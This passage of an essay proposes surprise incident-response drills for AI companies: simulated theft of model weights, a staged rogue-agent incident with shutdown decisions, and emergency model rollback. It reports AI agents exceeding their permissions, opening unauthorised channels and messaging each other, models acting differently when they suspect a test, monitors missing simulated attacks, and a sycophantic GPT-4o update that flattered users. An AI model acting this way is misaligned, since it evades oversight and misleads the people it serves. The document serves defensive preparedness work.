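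The bank must write a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the fix, the people responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed, but it does not receive a pass or fail grade. AI companies' after-action reports should also state the risk of leaving each weakness unfixed, because an executive who refuses to pay for a fix would then have to accept that risk in writing.

### What the British tests found

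The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, summarises 13 tests. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts and missed the early stages of attacks. Some were weak at detecting data as it left, or failed to spot malicious traffic that resembled ordinary traffic. Helpdesks gave access to callers after checking their identity poorly or not at all, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets.

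The Bank does not say how many firms had each weakness, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. But these were important financial firms in a country that has run such tests for more than ten years, and some still had trouble noticing data leaving. An AI company should not assume it would do better until it has tested itself.

The findings also suggest that lessons fade or spread slowly. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* "again" stressed basic security practices, and the 2025 edition warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place. Different firms may have taken part, so this does not prove that any one bank ignored its results.

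The firms also assessed their own handling of threat intelligence and scored above their targets in every area. Those scores can be consistent with the testers' findings, because a firm can have good intelligence about attackers without having good defences. But a firm relying on the self-assessment would have had little idea of what the testers would find.

### How secure weights are supposed to be

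*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for protecting weights and defines five security levels. It also identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company.

A system at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the theft a top priority.

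*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a detailed standard for level 5, the top level, which it describes as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable state attackers. Weights could still be stolen at this level, so a company at any level needs a plan for theft. The standard also aims to keep data centres productive and easy to update, since researchers have to use the weights every day.

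Current practice may be much less strict. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, although companies would probably restrict them more and more to data centres. A drill that tests only the data centre would miss a copy on a laptop, so a company should first list every place where its weights are stored.

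OpenAI said around 2023 that it let outsiders use its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. This guards against theft by customers but not by intruders or staff.

No public report appears to confirm that an intruder has copied the weights of a leading closed model from its developer. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company might not detect a theft or might choose not to disclose it.

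Attackers can also take a model's abilities without its weights, in ways that are better documented than weight theft. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had used large-scale distillation against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation trains one model on another's answers. The original weights never move, so a drill about outbound files would not test a company's defences against it. RAND has also extended its security levels to cover research know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

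### How long the company has

Weights are large, which gives defenders time. The time needed to copy a file is:

Time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because a byte contains eight bits. The table assumes a file of 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes, though real models may be much smaller or larger. The last column applies each speed to the earlier 3 a.m. example, in which 145 minutes passed between the start of the copying and the end of the last transfer.

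| Outbound speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Copied in 145 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.09 terabytes (54%) |
| 50 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 0.05 terabytes (3%) |

The company must detect and contain the theft before the copying finishes, so the same response is excellent at the lowest speed, adequate at the middle one and useless at the highest.

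A company can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If its drills show that it needs 12 hours to detect and stop a transfer, it would have to keep total outbound traffic from where it stores the weights below about 370 megabits per second, or half that for a safety factor of two. This may be easier than making people respond faster at night. The calculation should use the smallest usable version of the model and the combined speed of every outbound connection, or it will overestimate the time available.

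A company should drill both fast and slow transfers, because a slow one gives it longer to respond but is harder to notice. If a transfer at 50 megabits per second began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 71% of the file would already have left.

### Setting up the drill

The control team creates a 2-terabyte decoy file of random numbers and names it after an invented model. It stores the decoy in a separate area, under the same monitoring and access rules as real weights. A hidden mark lets the team recognise any copy. A tester then sends the decoy to a server the company has rented for the drill, with the cloud provider's written agreement. No real weights move, and the tester's account can't open them.

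The tester starts with working access, so the drill does not show whether a thief could get in. Finding that out requires a longer test like the banks'. But the drill takes one night instead of 12 weeks, and the tester has no reason to look for weaknesses around the real weights.

The monitoring must treat the decoy exactly as it would treat real weights. If the control team has to write a special rule to trigger the alarm, the drill tests only that rule.

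At 1 gigabit per second, the injects could be:

| When | Inject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A tester begins to copy the decoy | Whether monitoring raises an alert within 30 minutes |
| 45 minutes later, if there is no alert | A controller phones the on-call engineer as a colleague who has noticed a strange transfer | Whether a person's report starts a response |
| When responders suspend the tester's account | A second test account resumes the copying | Whether they look for other access |
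| 10 minutes after the copying stops | A controller playing an administrator offers to wipe and rebuild the affected machine | Whether they protect the evidence |
| 30 minutes after the copying stops | A controller playing a product manager asks for the connection back | Whether they check that it is safe first |

If nobody responds, the decoy finishes copying after 4 hours and 27 minutes. The control team records this as a complete theft, even if it then rewinds the scenario for practice.

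### Five decisions and their pass standards

Like a bank, an AI company can set a standard for each decision in the drill without grading the whole drill as a pass or fail. The times below are suggestions. "Recognition" means the moment when responders conclude that they may be dealing with a real theft.

| Decision | Pass standard |
|---|---|
| Cut outbound traffic | The copying stops for good within 2 hours 13 minutes of the start, before half the decoy has left |
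| Revoke access | Both test accounts, and every password and key they used, stop working within an hour of recognition |
| Preserve evidence | Responders save the logs and a copy of the machine before anyone changes it, and later calculate the amount copied to within 10% |
| Call law enforcement | The person named in the plan decides within two hours of recognition and writes down the reason |
| Tell the board | A director hears within three hours of recognition what staff know, what they suspect and what they have done |

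The limit of 2 hours 13 minutes is half the copying time because a real thief's connection might be twice as fast. The response in the 3 a.m. example would have missed this limit by 12 minutes but still stopped the copy before it finished.

The on-call engineer should be able to cut the traffic without asking anyone, because the company can reverse the decision. Each minute of delay lets the intruder take another 7.5 gigabytes, which is a reason not to keep watching to find out how far the break-in extends, as some investigators may prefer. Watching can be wise when an intruder is only looking around. The responders should cut as narrowly as the evidence allows. The decoy's storage area carries no customer traffic, so a cut there harms nobody. If someone is about to disconnect anything larger, a control-team member stops them and records what they would have done.

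Suspending one account is the natural first step when **revoking access**, but tired responders may think they have then finished. The second account tests whether they keep investigating. They pass if they trace everything the first account touched without waiting for another alert.

The drill can test the company's **evidence** about a theft unusually well, because the control team knows exactly how much of the decoy left, when, and where it went. In a real theft, the chief executive, the police and others will ask whether the thief has the whole file. If responders get this badly wrong in a drill, the company probably isn't keeping the records it would need.

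A call to **law enforcement** brings in outsiders, so a second person should approve it. During the drill, the call goes to a controller playing the officer, just as the banks' control teams stop mandatory calls from reaching outsiders. Deciding not to call yet can count as a pass if the reason is good. Whoever decides should also note which legal reporting deadlines have started. The company can make a separate, announced call to check whether its real contact still works there.

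The banks' rules let the whole board know about a test in advance, so their tests may not show how directors respond to a surprise. An AI company could tell only one director, who would take the call and judge it. A good report to the board at 5 a.m. might be: "Someone copied up to half of a model file. We stopped it at 3:50 and don't yet know who it was." The director would fail a report that the weights are safe unless the evidence supported it.

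### When an outsider claims to have the weights

In another version of the drill, the company gets its first warning after the theft. A controller writes to the public support address, claims to have the weights of an unreleased model and threatens to publish them in 48 hours unless the company pays. The message calls the model by the decoy's invented name. Before sending it, the control team tosses a coin to decide whether the controller has a copy or is bluffing. If the claims were always true, staff would learn to believe them without checking.

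The message first has to reach the security team. A support worker who receives several absurd threats a week may delete this one. A reasonable standard is that the security team receives the message within an hour of somebody opening it.

The responders then have to verify the claim. Samples of the model's writing prove little, because someone could produce them with ordinary access to the model or with a distilled imitation. A better method is to choose positions in the file at random, ask the claimant for the numbers stored there, and compare the answers with the company's own copy. If the claimant holds a fraction f of the file and the company asks for k positions, the chance that the claimant has them all is:

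fᵏ

Someone with half the file would have the numbers at all 20 random positions about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). The company must never send its own numbers for the claimant to confirm. In a real case, it should accept near matches, because a thief may have stored the numbers at lower precision.

A wrong answer is less conclusive than a right one because the claimant may have an earlier version of the model, so responders should check the answer against earlier versions too. A claimant who refuses to answer may be bluffing or just cautious, and the company then has to rely on its own records. After four hours, responders can legitimately report that they cannot tell yet. After 24 hours, they should have correctly determined whether the weights were stolen if the controller cooperated, and nobody should have publicly confirmed or denied the theft before then.

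If the claim is true, the company cannot undo the theft. Paying the claimant does not guarantee deletion, because they could promise to delete the file and still keep a copy. Police may persuade a website to take down a published copy, but this only slows its spread.

The company can still close the route that the thief used, in case the thief returns for the next model. It can also work out what the stolen model could do in the wrong hands without the safety filters that run on the company's own servers. It can then warn the government and anyone who might be attacked with the model's help. To pass the drill, the responders must have a plan that doesn't depend on getting the weights back and, within 24 hours, a list of who needs a warning, what each of them can do about it and who will call them.

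The surprise should end there. The next day, the company should hold an announced tabletop exercise to practice deciding whether to pay and what to tell the public, using whatever facts the responders established overnight. The Commission's rules likewise mention war games for testing strategic decisions when a covert test cannot continue.

### Suspicion of staff

One objection to these drills is that they teach colleagues to see one another as thieves. A company can't avoid this by simulating only foreign hackers, because insiders are a large part of the threat. Participants in the Bank of England's CBEST tests must always discuss a scenario with a malicious insider. The Bank says such scenarios test the controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner than at the edge. It suggests making them realistic by using real staff profiles and devices, with the staff's involvement.

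The banks address this mainly by banning threats and bribes, including privacy rules in the test plan, setting no pass mark and holding a joint review afterwards. These measures restrain the testers and reassure the defenders once the test is over, but they do less for an employee whom a security analyst has suspected for six weeks. In the Eligible Receiver exercise, NSA security staff investigated their own agency's lawyer as a possible spy.

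The objection is strong against a long insider test that a company runs casually, but a one-night drill greatly reduces the problem. The company can use the account of a volunteer from the control team, tell the head of personnel to block any disciplinary action, and clear the volunteer's name in front of the responders the next morning.

### Outages and exposed weaknesses

Banks accept some risk of an outage, but the Commission's rules require the tests only for firms that are important and technically mature enough to justify them. External testers must have insurance and at least five references. An AI company that has never restored its systems from a backup should do that before it tries a live drill. The main precautions for the decoy drill are to check that the network has a gigabit per second to spare and to keep someone on the control team who can restore a connection within minutes.

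The drill also produces a description of how to steal from the company without being noticed. Banks use code names for their tests and limit who can read the full reports. Under CBEST, they remove personal information and technical details before sharing reports with the regulator. The Bank of England then publishes the findings from many firms together, so readers can't tell which bank had a particular weakness.

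That last protection would be harder to copy. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers of a combined report on three of them would immediately try to guess which company each finding described. An industry body could wait to publish until it had several years of results. But keeping the findings private doesn't fix the weaknesses, and a thief may discover them on their own.

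The drill can also leave a new weakness behind. The ECB requires testers to remove their tools and delete the passwords they collected, and warns that old backups may contain copies of the tools. After the decoy drill, somebody outside the control team should check that both test accounts are gone, because a real thief could use a forgotten account with access to the storage system.

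## A surprise drill for a rogue AI agent

Cutting the connection stops a thief from copying more model weights, but it may not stop a rogue AI agent, which may have started other processes, obtained credentials and logged on to another company's systems by the time anyone reads the first alert. Responders then have to decide how much to shut down before they know how far the problem has spread. Researchers have published several response plans since July 2025, but none appears to include a live drill that a company could copy.

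### Four response plans

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Apollo Research playbook by Stix and colleagues, which proposed the three degrees of loss of control, is mainly about prevention. They advise limiting where an AI system works, which tools it has and what it may do with them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do once prevention has failed. In the blog post *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) divides the first three days into four periods and invites criticism.

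| Plan | Who acts | In what order | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | Developers detect and contain; governments set definitions and reporting rules | Detection, escalation, containment | Developers should hold regular training exercises to check their escalation protocols |
| Stix and colleagues, November 2025 | Governments and whoever deploys the system | Limits first; it calls for emergency plans without listing their steps | Its main recommendations include attack tests of AI systems, but no staff drills |
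| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | Developers first, then national authorities | Containment, removal of the threat, recovery | None |
| Xiyue, August 2026 | The company, then an independent evaluator, then officials | Save evidence (hours 0–6), verify (6–24), decide on wider measures (24–48), inform the public (48–72) | A passing mention of rehearsal |

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversarial incidents. In an accident, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers should cut the systems off and allow a quick reset, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices crash. If a system is working against the people trying to stop it, officials should authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. These measures range from ones that affect at most one data centre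 to shutting down power supplies. A company's drill belongs at the mild end, where Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only ones who can stop an adversarial incident from growing.

An on-call engineer can't tell from one alert whether an agent has misread its instructions or is resisting control, and Gruetzemacher leaves open how to tell the two apart. A company should therefore stop the agent quickly, as it would in an accident, but restart it slowly in case it is resisting control.

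The plans also have different first steps. Xiyue starts by preserving evidence, and Gruetzemacher starts with containment. A company can usually do both by suspending the agent's process instead of ending it, because a suspended process keeps the contents of its memory for investigators.

In Xiyue's plan, government officials make the major decisions on the second day. That may be soon enough for decisions such as whether to warn foreign governments, but it is too late to stop an agent, so Xiyue sensibly leaves the first pause to the company.

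Existing exercises on loss of control have mostly rehearsed government decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior American security officials facing a "robot insurgency". RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in similar exercises wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds beforehand. An on-call engineer needs such a threshold even more because they have only minutes to decide.

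### Finding scenarios with hazard analysis

A control team could invent a scenario, but it would probably choose a failure that its members already worry about. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies a more systematic method that engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. STPA stands for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, and it has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
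2. Draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom, including people, teams and software.
3. Ask how each order could cause harm if someone failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or kept it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of those mistakes might happen.

Mylius's example is an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. One of the orders in the diagram is to shut the agent down. It can go wrong in four ways, and each suggests an inject for a drill:

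| Mistake with the shutdown order | Possible inject |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it during a real incident | The alert comes from a project in which strange behaviour is normal |
| Someone gives it when nothing is wrong | The alert comes from an approved job that nobody registered |
| Someone gives it too late | A controller playing a research manager asks for one more hour to finish an important run |
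| It stays in force too long | Investigators report that they have fixed the problem, and nobody mentions restarting |

Mylius examines the late order. The security team detects the agent's attempt to send out code but lets the agent finish urgent research, believing that closer monitoring will be enough. The team may also lack the authority to overrule the research managers. This is a good scenario for a surprise drill because everyone has a plausible reason to wait.

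In another of Mylius's scenarios, a software bug makes a reset command fail, and the system doesn't report the failure. A drill should therefore require responders to confirm from a second source that a process has stopped.

Mylius argues that companies worried about how long the analysis takes can start with the worst losses, and cites a Google trial in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". A control team that needs one scenario could probably finish in an afternoon by analysing only the shutdown order.

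The method can also make companies less reliant on hindsight. Mylius's list of hazards, published ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, included an agent creating unauthorised communication channels. Its example was a connection to an outside service, which doesn't exactly match what happened, but a company using the list could have asked what its staff would do if they found such a channel.

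### Staging a harmless incident

The control team writes a short program that contains no AI model. The program carries out a fixed list of actions and stops automatically after four hours. It runs under a test account that can reach only dummy files and a dummy website. The company's ordinary monitoring must treat the program like any other agent.

The team also takes logs from an old, harmless agent run and edits them to match what the program does. Responders need the logs because they would normally check the agent's instructions and reasoning first, and they need the program so that there is something to stop.

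Suppose the drill starts at 6 a.m. on a Saturday. An agent assigned to tidy up test files appears to have opened a storage area used for training models and logged on to a partner company's website. The times below are suggestions:

| Step | What the control team does | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Lets the monitoring system send its alert | Someone on call opens the alert within 5 minutes |
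| Declare | Makes sure that no record of an approval exists | Someone declares an incident within 30 minutes of the alert |
| Suspend | Has the program start two more processes, both visible in the job records | All three stop within 15 minutes of the declaration, and someone confirms it |
| Revoke credentials | Gives the program three test passwords | None of them works 30 minutes after the declaration |
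| Preserve records | Offers, as an administrator, to wipe the machine | Responders first save the logs, the agent's instructions and the model version |
| Warn outsiders | Plays the partner company's security contact | The contact hears what happened within two hours of the declaration |
| Restart | Asks, as a research manager, to resume work at 9 a.m. | Nobody restarts the agent until a named person has approved it in writing |

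Responders are most likely to hesitate when deciding whether to declare an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. Level 3 means that several incidents show a consistent pattern, and level 4 can involve measurable harm or evidence that an AI system is strategically concealing something. The scale may help analysts who follow trends over months, but an engineer with a single alert can't apply it. A simpler rule is to declare an incident if an agent has acted outside its written permissions and nobody with the authority to approve the action says they approved it.

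The drill should continue well past the declaration of an incident, because a real response may lose the most time after that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an incident in which its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, nearly nine-tenths of the total time.

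The warning to outsiders should be short and should separate what responders saw from what they think it means. At 8 a.m. they might say: "One of our agents logged on to your site at 5:52. We have stopped it and don't yet know what it read." Waiting for a full explanation would delay the partner in checking its own systems.

The person approving a restart should first know why the agent broke its limits, whether any other agent did the same, and whether every credential has been replaced. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July 2026, repairing the software was not enough. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The agent could first run for a day with no network access while a person reads its logs.

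### Stopping every agent or waiting an hour

Suspending the one agent in the alert disrupts very little work, so the engineer should do it immediately. Deciding whether to stop all the others is harder. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, so a general stop could interrupt most of a company's research. A company may have options in between. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

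Here are invented costs for a company that can either stop every agent now or investigate for an hour first. The table assumes that an hour is long enough to find out whether the incident is real:

| Decision | False alarm | Real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every agent now | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| Wait an hour, then stop if the incident is real | $0 | $12.5 million |

A needless stop wastes $0.5 million of work. A real incident costs $3 million in repairs and lost time even if the company stops at once, and waiting adds $9.5 million of harm. If p is the probability that the incident is real, the average costs in millions of dollars are:

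Stopping now = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 3p

Waiting = 12.5p

Stopping is cheaper when 0.5 × (1 − p) is less than 9.5p, which means when p is greater than 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 9.5), or 5%. In general, if S is the cost of a needless stop and H is the extra harm from waiting, the company should stop when:

p > S ÷ (S + H)

The threshold rises to 20% if waiting would add only $2 million of harm, and falls to 1% if it would add $49.5 million. Gruetzemacher likewise proposes that the damage needed to justify a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure itself would cause. The formula adds to this the engineer's uncertainty about whether there is an incident.

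Since the engineer has already suspended the first agent, p should be the probability that the incident is real and involves other agents. Suppose the alert has a 20% chance of being real, and a real incident has a 10% chance of involving other agents. Then p is 2%, so the engineer should leave the other agents running and investigate. If the logs then show agents exchanging messages that nobody intended, the chance that a real incident involves other agents might rise to 50%. That raises p to 10%, and the engineer should stop them all.

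H is the hardest figure to estimate, and companies will tend to set it too low. It has to include unlikely disasters and harm to outsiders, such as the partner whose site the agent entered. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage would add $10 million to H and lower the threshold from 5% to 2.5%.

With a 5% threshold, the company could be right to stop every agent each time and still have 19 false alarms for each real incident it catches. Few managers would tolerate that many. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall that incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is easy, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Executives should therefore agree to the figures and sign them before any emergency. An after-action report should judge the engineer by the evidence available at the time,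 whether or not the alarm turned out to be real.

The control team can test the rule by varying the evidence. In one drill it might point to a single agent and in the next to several, so that the right answer changes. If the engineer orders a general stop, a controller intercepts the order, records the time and stops only the drill's own processes. The company should test the real command separately, in an announced exercise at a quiet hour, because an untested command may miss some agents.

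### Responders who rely on AI

Responders may be using the same model they suspect. It might summarise their logs, write their search commands or decide which alerts they see. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. A general stop could also shut down the responders' own AI tools when they need them.

The control team can test this by announcing, right after the declaration, that nobody may use any model from the suspected family. The responders then have to continue with a different model or by hand. The drill would show how much time responders would lose in a switch like Hugging Face's in July. If they can't find the suspicious job without the model's help, the company needs to train them to do so.

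Secrecy is also harder in a company full of AI agents. An agent that can search shared documents, calendars and chat could find the drill plan and mention it to an employee who asks what is happening on Saturday. The control team should keep the plan on paper or on a machine that no agent can reach, turn off automatic notes in its meetings, and avoid using the company's own assistant to write the injects. The company should also keep the after-action report out of the data it uses to train future models.

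The drill should use a scripted program rather than a live model instructed to misbehave. A live model would look more realistic, but Pistillo and colleagues note that models, like human reviewers, behave differently when they suspect a test. The model might behave well only because it had recognised the drill, or it might misbehave and do real damage. The drill should test people and systems, and leave the model's behaviour to separate evaluations. A script also does the same thing every time, so the company can compare one night shift with another.

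An AI monitor can still affect the result if it recognises that the activity is scripted. The control team should read the monitor's output afterwards and discard the detection time if the monitor labelled the activity as a test. The team should also record which steps people took and which the software took. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. If these work, a drill will need to test whether people understand what the software stopped and who may restart it.

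Short tests can supplement the full drill. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review AI monitors' alerts, although other industries routinely test staff in similar roles. American airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the testers already know. An AI company could add one invented case to its reviewers' queue each month and record whether they notice it.

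A different drill would test how responders handle a sudden flood of alerts. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them after automatic filtering. At that rate, staff would take almost two years to get through 5,000 alerts that needed human review, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency. In the drill, a control team could send 300 replayed alerts within ten minutes, most of them caused by one agent. Responders pass if they look for the common cause instead of reading the alerts one at a time.

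### What a company cannot stop alone

If an agent runs on servers the company controls, stopping it can be simple. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall, adding that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He thinks a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so pulling one plug wouldn't stop them.

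Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, set out six increasingly drastic ways to respond. The last column here suggests how an AI company could rehearse each one:

| Response | Who has to act | Why it might fail | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The activity is hidden, or nobody is watching closely | Surprise drill |
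| Voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer and cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about | Surprise drill, with the provider's agreement |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control | Surprise drill for the decision, announced test of the command |
| Shutting down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Announced call to the operator |
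| Compulsory network disconnection | Network companies | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers don't fit | Tabletop exercise |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator and government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Tabletop exercise |

Colgan and colleagues concluded that American authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough today. They would first have to find the right building, and if the companies involved refused to act, the authorities would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown. Even then, cutting grid power might change little, because in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The paper covers only the United States and assumes that the agent can't quickly move to other computers. If it can, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

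The developer may also be unable to act. In the paper's main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the servers, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

A developer could use this scenario for a second surprise drill. A controller playing a hospital's security manager calls the developer's public number and reports that an agent built on the developer's model is attacking the hospital. The responders pass if, within an hour, they have identified the customer, reached someone there and found out who operates the data centre. They fail if they promise to switch the agent off, because the hospital might then delay protecting itself.

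Congress is considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September 2026. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how to carry out that decision. A law could partly address this by requiring developers to demonstrate a shutdown each year, including the calls to their cloud providers.

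Hardware might eventually help. Mark Nitzberg, director of an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working unless they received a regular message from the authorities. This would meet Gruetzemacher's condition that a broken circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected. But it would also add an emergency to rehearse, because a fault in the messages could shut down hospitals' computers as well as the rogue agent.

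### Agents that hide what they are doing

The drill described here starts with an alert, but a dangerous agent may not trigger one. Critics could fairly say that such drills prepare a company for incidents it would probably have survived anyway. Repeated good results might persuade executives that they can control a system whose worst behaviour they have never seen.

Monitoring tests support the first part of this objection. According to Axios, Anthropic tried its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. It never caught half of them, and it caught only 8 every time. These were meant to be difficult, so the results don't show how often monitoring would miss a real incident. But a drill about the response cannot make up for a missing alert:

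Chance of stopping an incident = chance of an alert × chance of a good response to it

If monitoring detects half of all incidents and staff respond well to 90% of alerts, the company stops 45% of incidents. Perfect responses would raise this only to 50%, so the company should spend additional money on monitoring first.

Some drills can start without an alert. Responders might first hear of the incident from the hospital's call, or from an employee who notices that an agent's account is working on a project that ended last month. In one drill a year, a controller could also tell responders after the declaration not to trust the company's own monitoring. They would then have to check what happened against records held by someone else, such as the cloud provider.

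A scripted program still can't react to responders the way a real adversary could. A controller could choose which prepared process starts next based on what the responders do, but the drill would be limited to tactics its writers had thought of. For the most severe cases, no drill offers much assurance, and the company has to rely on limiting what its agents can reach.

The objection is a weaker argument against holding drills at all. The known incidents were limited and left visible signs, yet OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after finding that its agents were exchanging messages. A company that can't stop an agent it has seen is unlikely to stop one that hides. The danger of false assurance comes mainly from how executives describe the result. A drill can support the claim "We stopped three test processes 40 minutes after an alert", but "We can stop our agents" also depends on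 how many real incidents would have raised an alert, so a board that hears it should also ask for the monitoring results.

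## A surprise drill for emergency model rollback

Withdrawing a public model can interrupt the work of millions of people, far more than the single job interrupted by suspending one AI agent. No company would want to try this for the first time in an emergency, but rehearsing it on real customers is also risky. Large software companies face a similar problem with their data centres, and Google has dealt with it since 2006 by deliberately breaking its own live systems.

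### Google's disaster tests

Google's reliability engineers founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual exercise that lasts several days and takes the work of hundreds of people. Engineers switch off real equipment, and the organisers stop leaders and key experts from helping, to find out whether everyone else can cope.

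In one exercise, the organisers took down several groups of servers and some offices without notice. A fictionalised sidebar to the article suggests that staff soon learned the cause. In it, an on-call engineer sees an outage on a dashboard, and an email then explains that zombies have cut off a data centre as part of the exercise. Staff had to deal with a real outage but did not have to fear that a disaster had caused it.

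In Google's DiRT exercise, a technical team drawn from several departments reviewed every test, and each test needed a plan for undoing it. A team that already knew its service would fail a test could say so and skip it, but a team that expected to pass still had to take it. AI companies should copy this rule, because a company that knows it can't roll back a model learns nothing by cutting off customers to prove it. Staff in a command centre monitored all the tests and reversed any that went wrong. Even so, DiRT caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue.

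Many of the faults involved people and procedures. In a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters, an approvals system correctly switched to another site, but everyone who could approve anything was on the disconnected campus, and only they could change the list of approvers. When a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators, nobody there could find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

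The first exercise also showed that only one person could find the emergency communications plan and join the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line held only 40. The first exercise had too few callers to reveal that limit.

### Meta's storm drills

Facebook, now Meta, ran "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On October 4, 2021, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command that accidentally disconnected all the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. A bug in a checking tool let the command through. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for more than six hours, according to @Scale (2023), a site for engineers.

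Facebook (2021) explained that the failure also broke many of the tools its engineers would have used to investigate. Their usual remote connection and its backup were both down, so they had to go to the data centres, where strict security slowed them. Staff had never rehearsed losing the whole network, but the storm drills helped once it was back. They had practised bringing services back gradually, which mattered because restoring all the traffic at once could have overloaded the electrical systems.

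An AI company could have the same problem if its controls for withdrawing a model depended on the model being withdrawn. For example, an AI agent running on that model might have to approve the change or monitor the servers during it. The drill should therefore require responders to work without the suspect model, as in the rogue-agent drill.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

When the Future of Life Institute asked about rollback, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

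| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Over the next two days | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | The full rollback begins |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

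The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had also supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its longer account, OpenAI doesn't say when the first complaint arrived.

OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault and up to two more to contain it. The rollback alone took twice the 12 hours allowed in the institute's survey question. OpenAI said it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. This was reasonable because the change to the instructions had already removed much of the harm. A drill should time both the partial fix and the rollback, since a quick partial fix gives responders time to roll back carefully.

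Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

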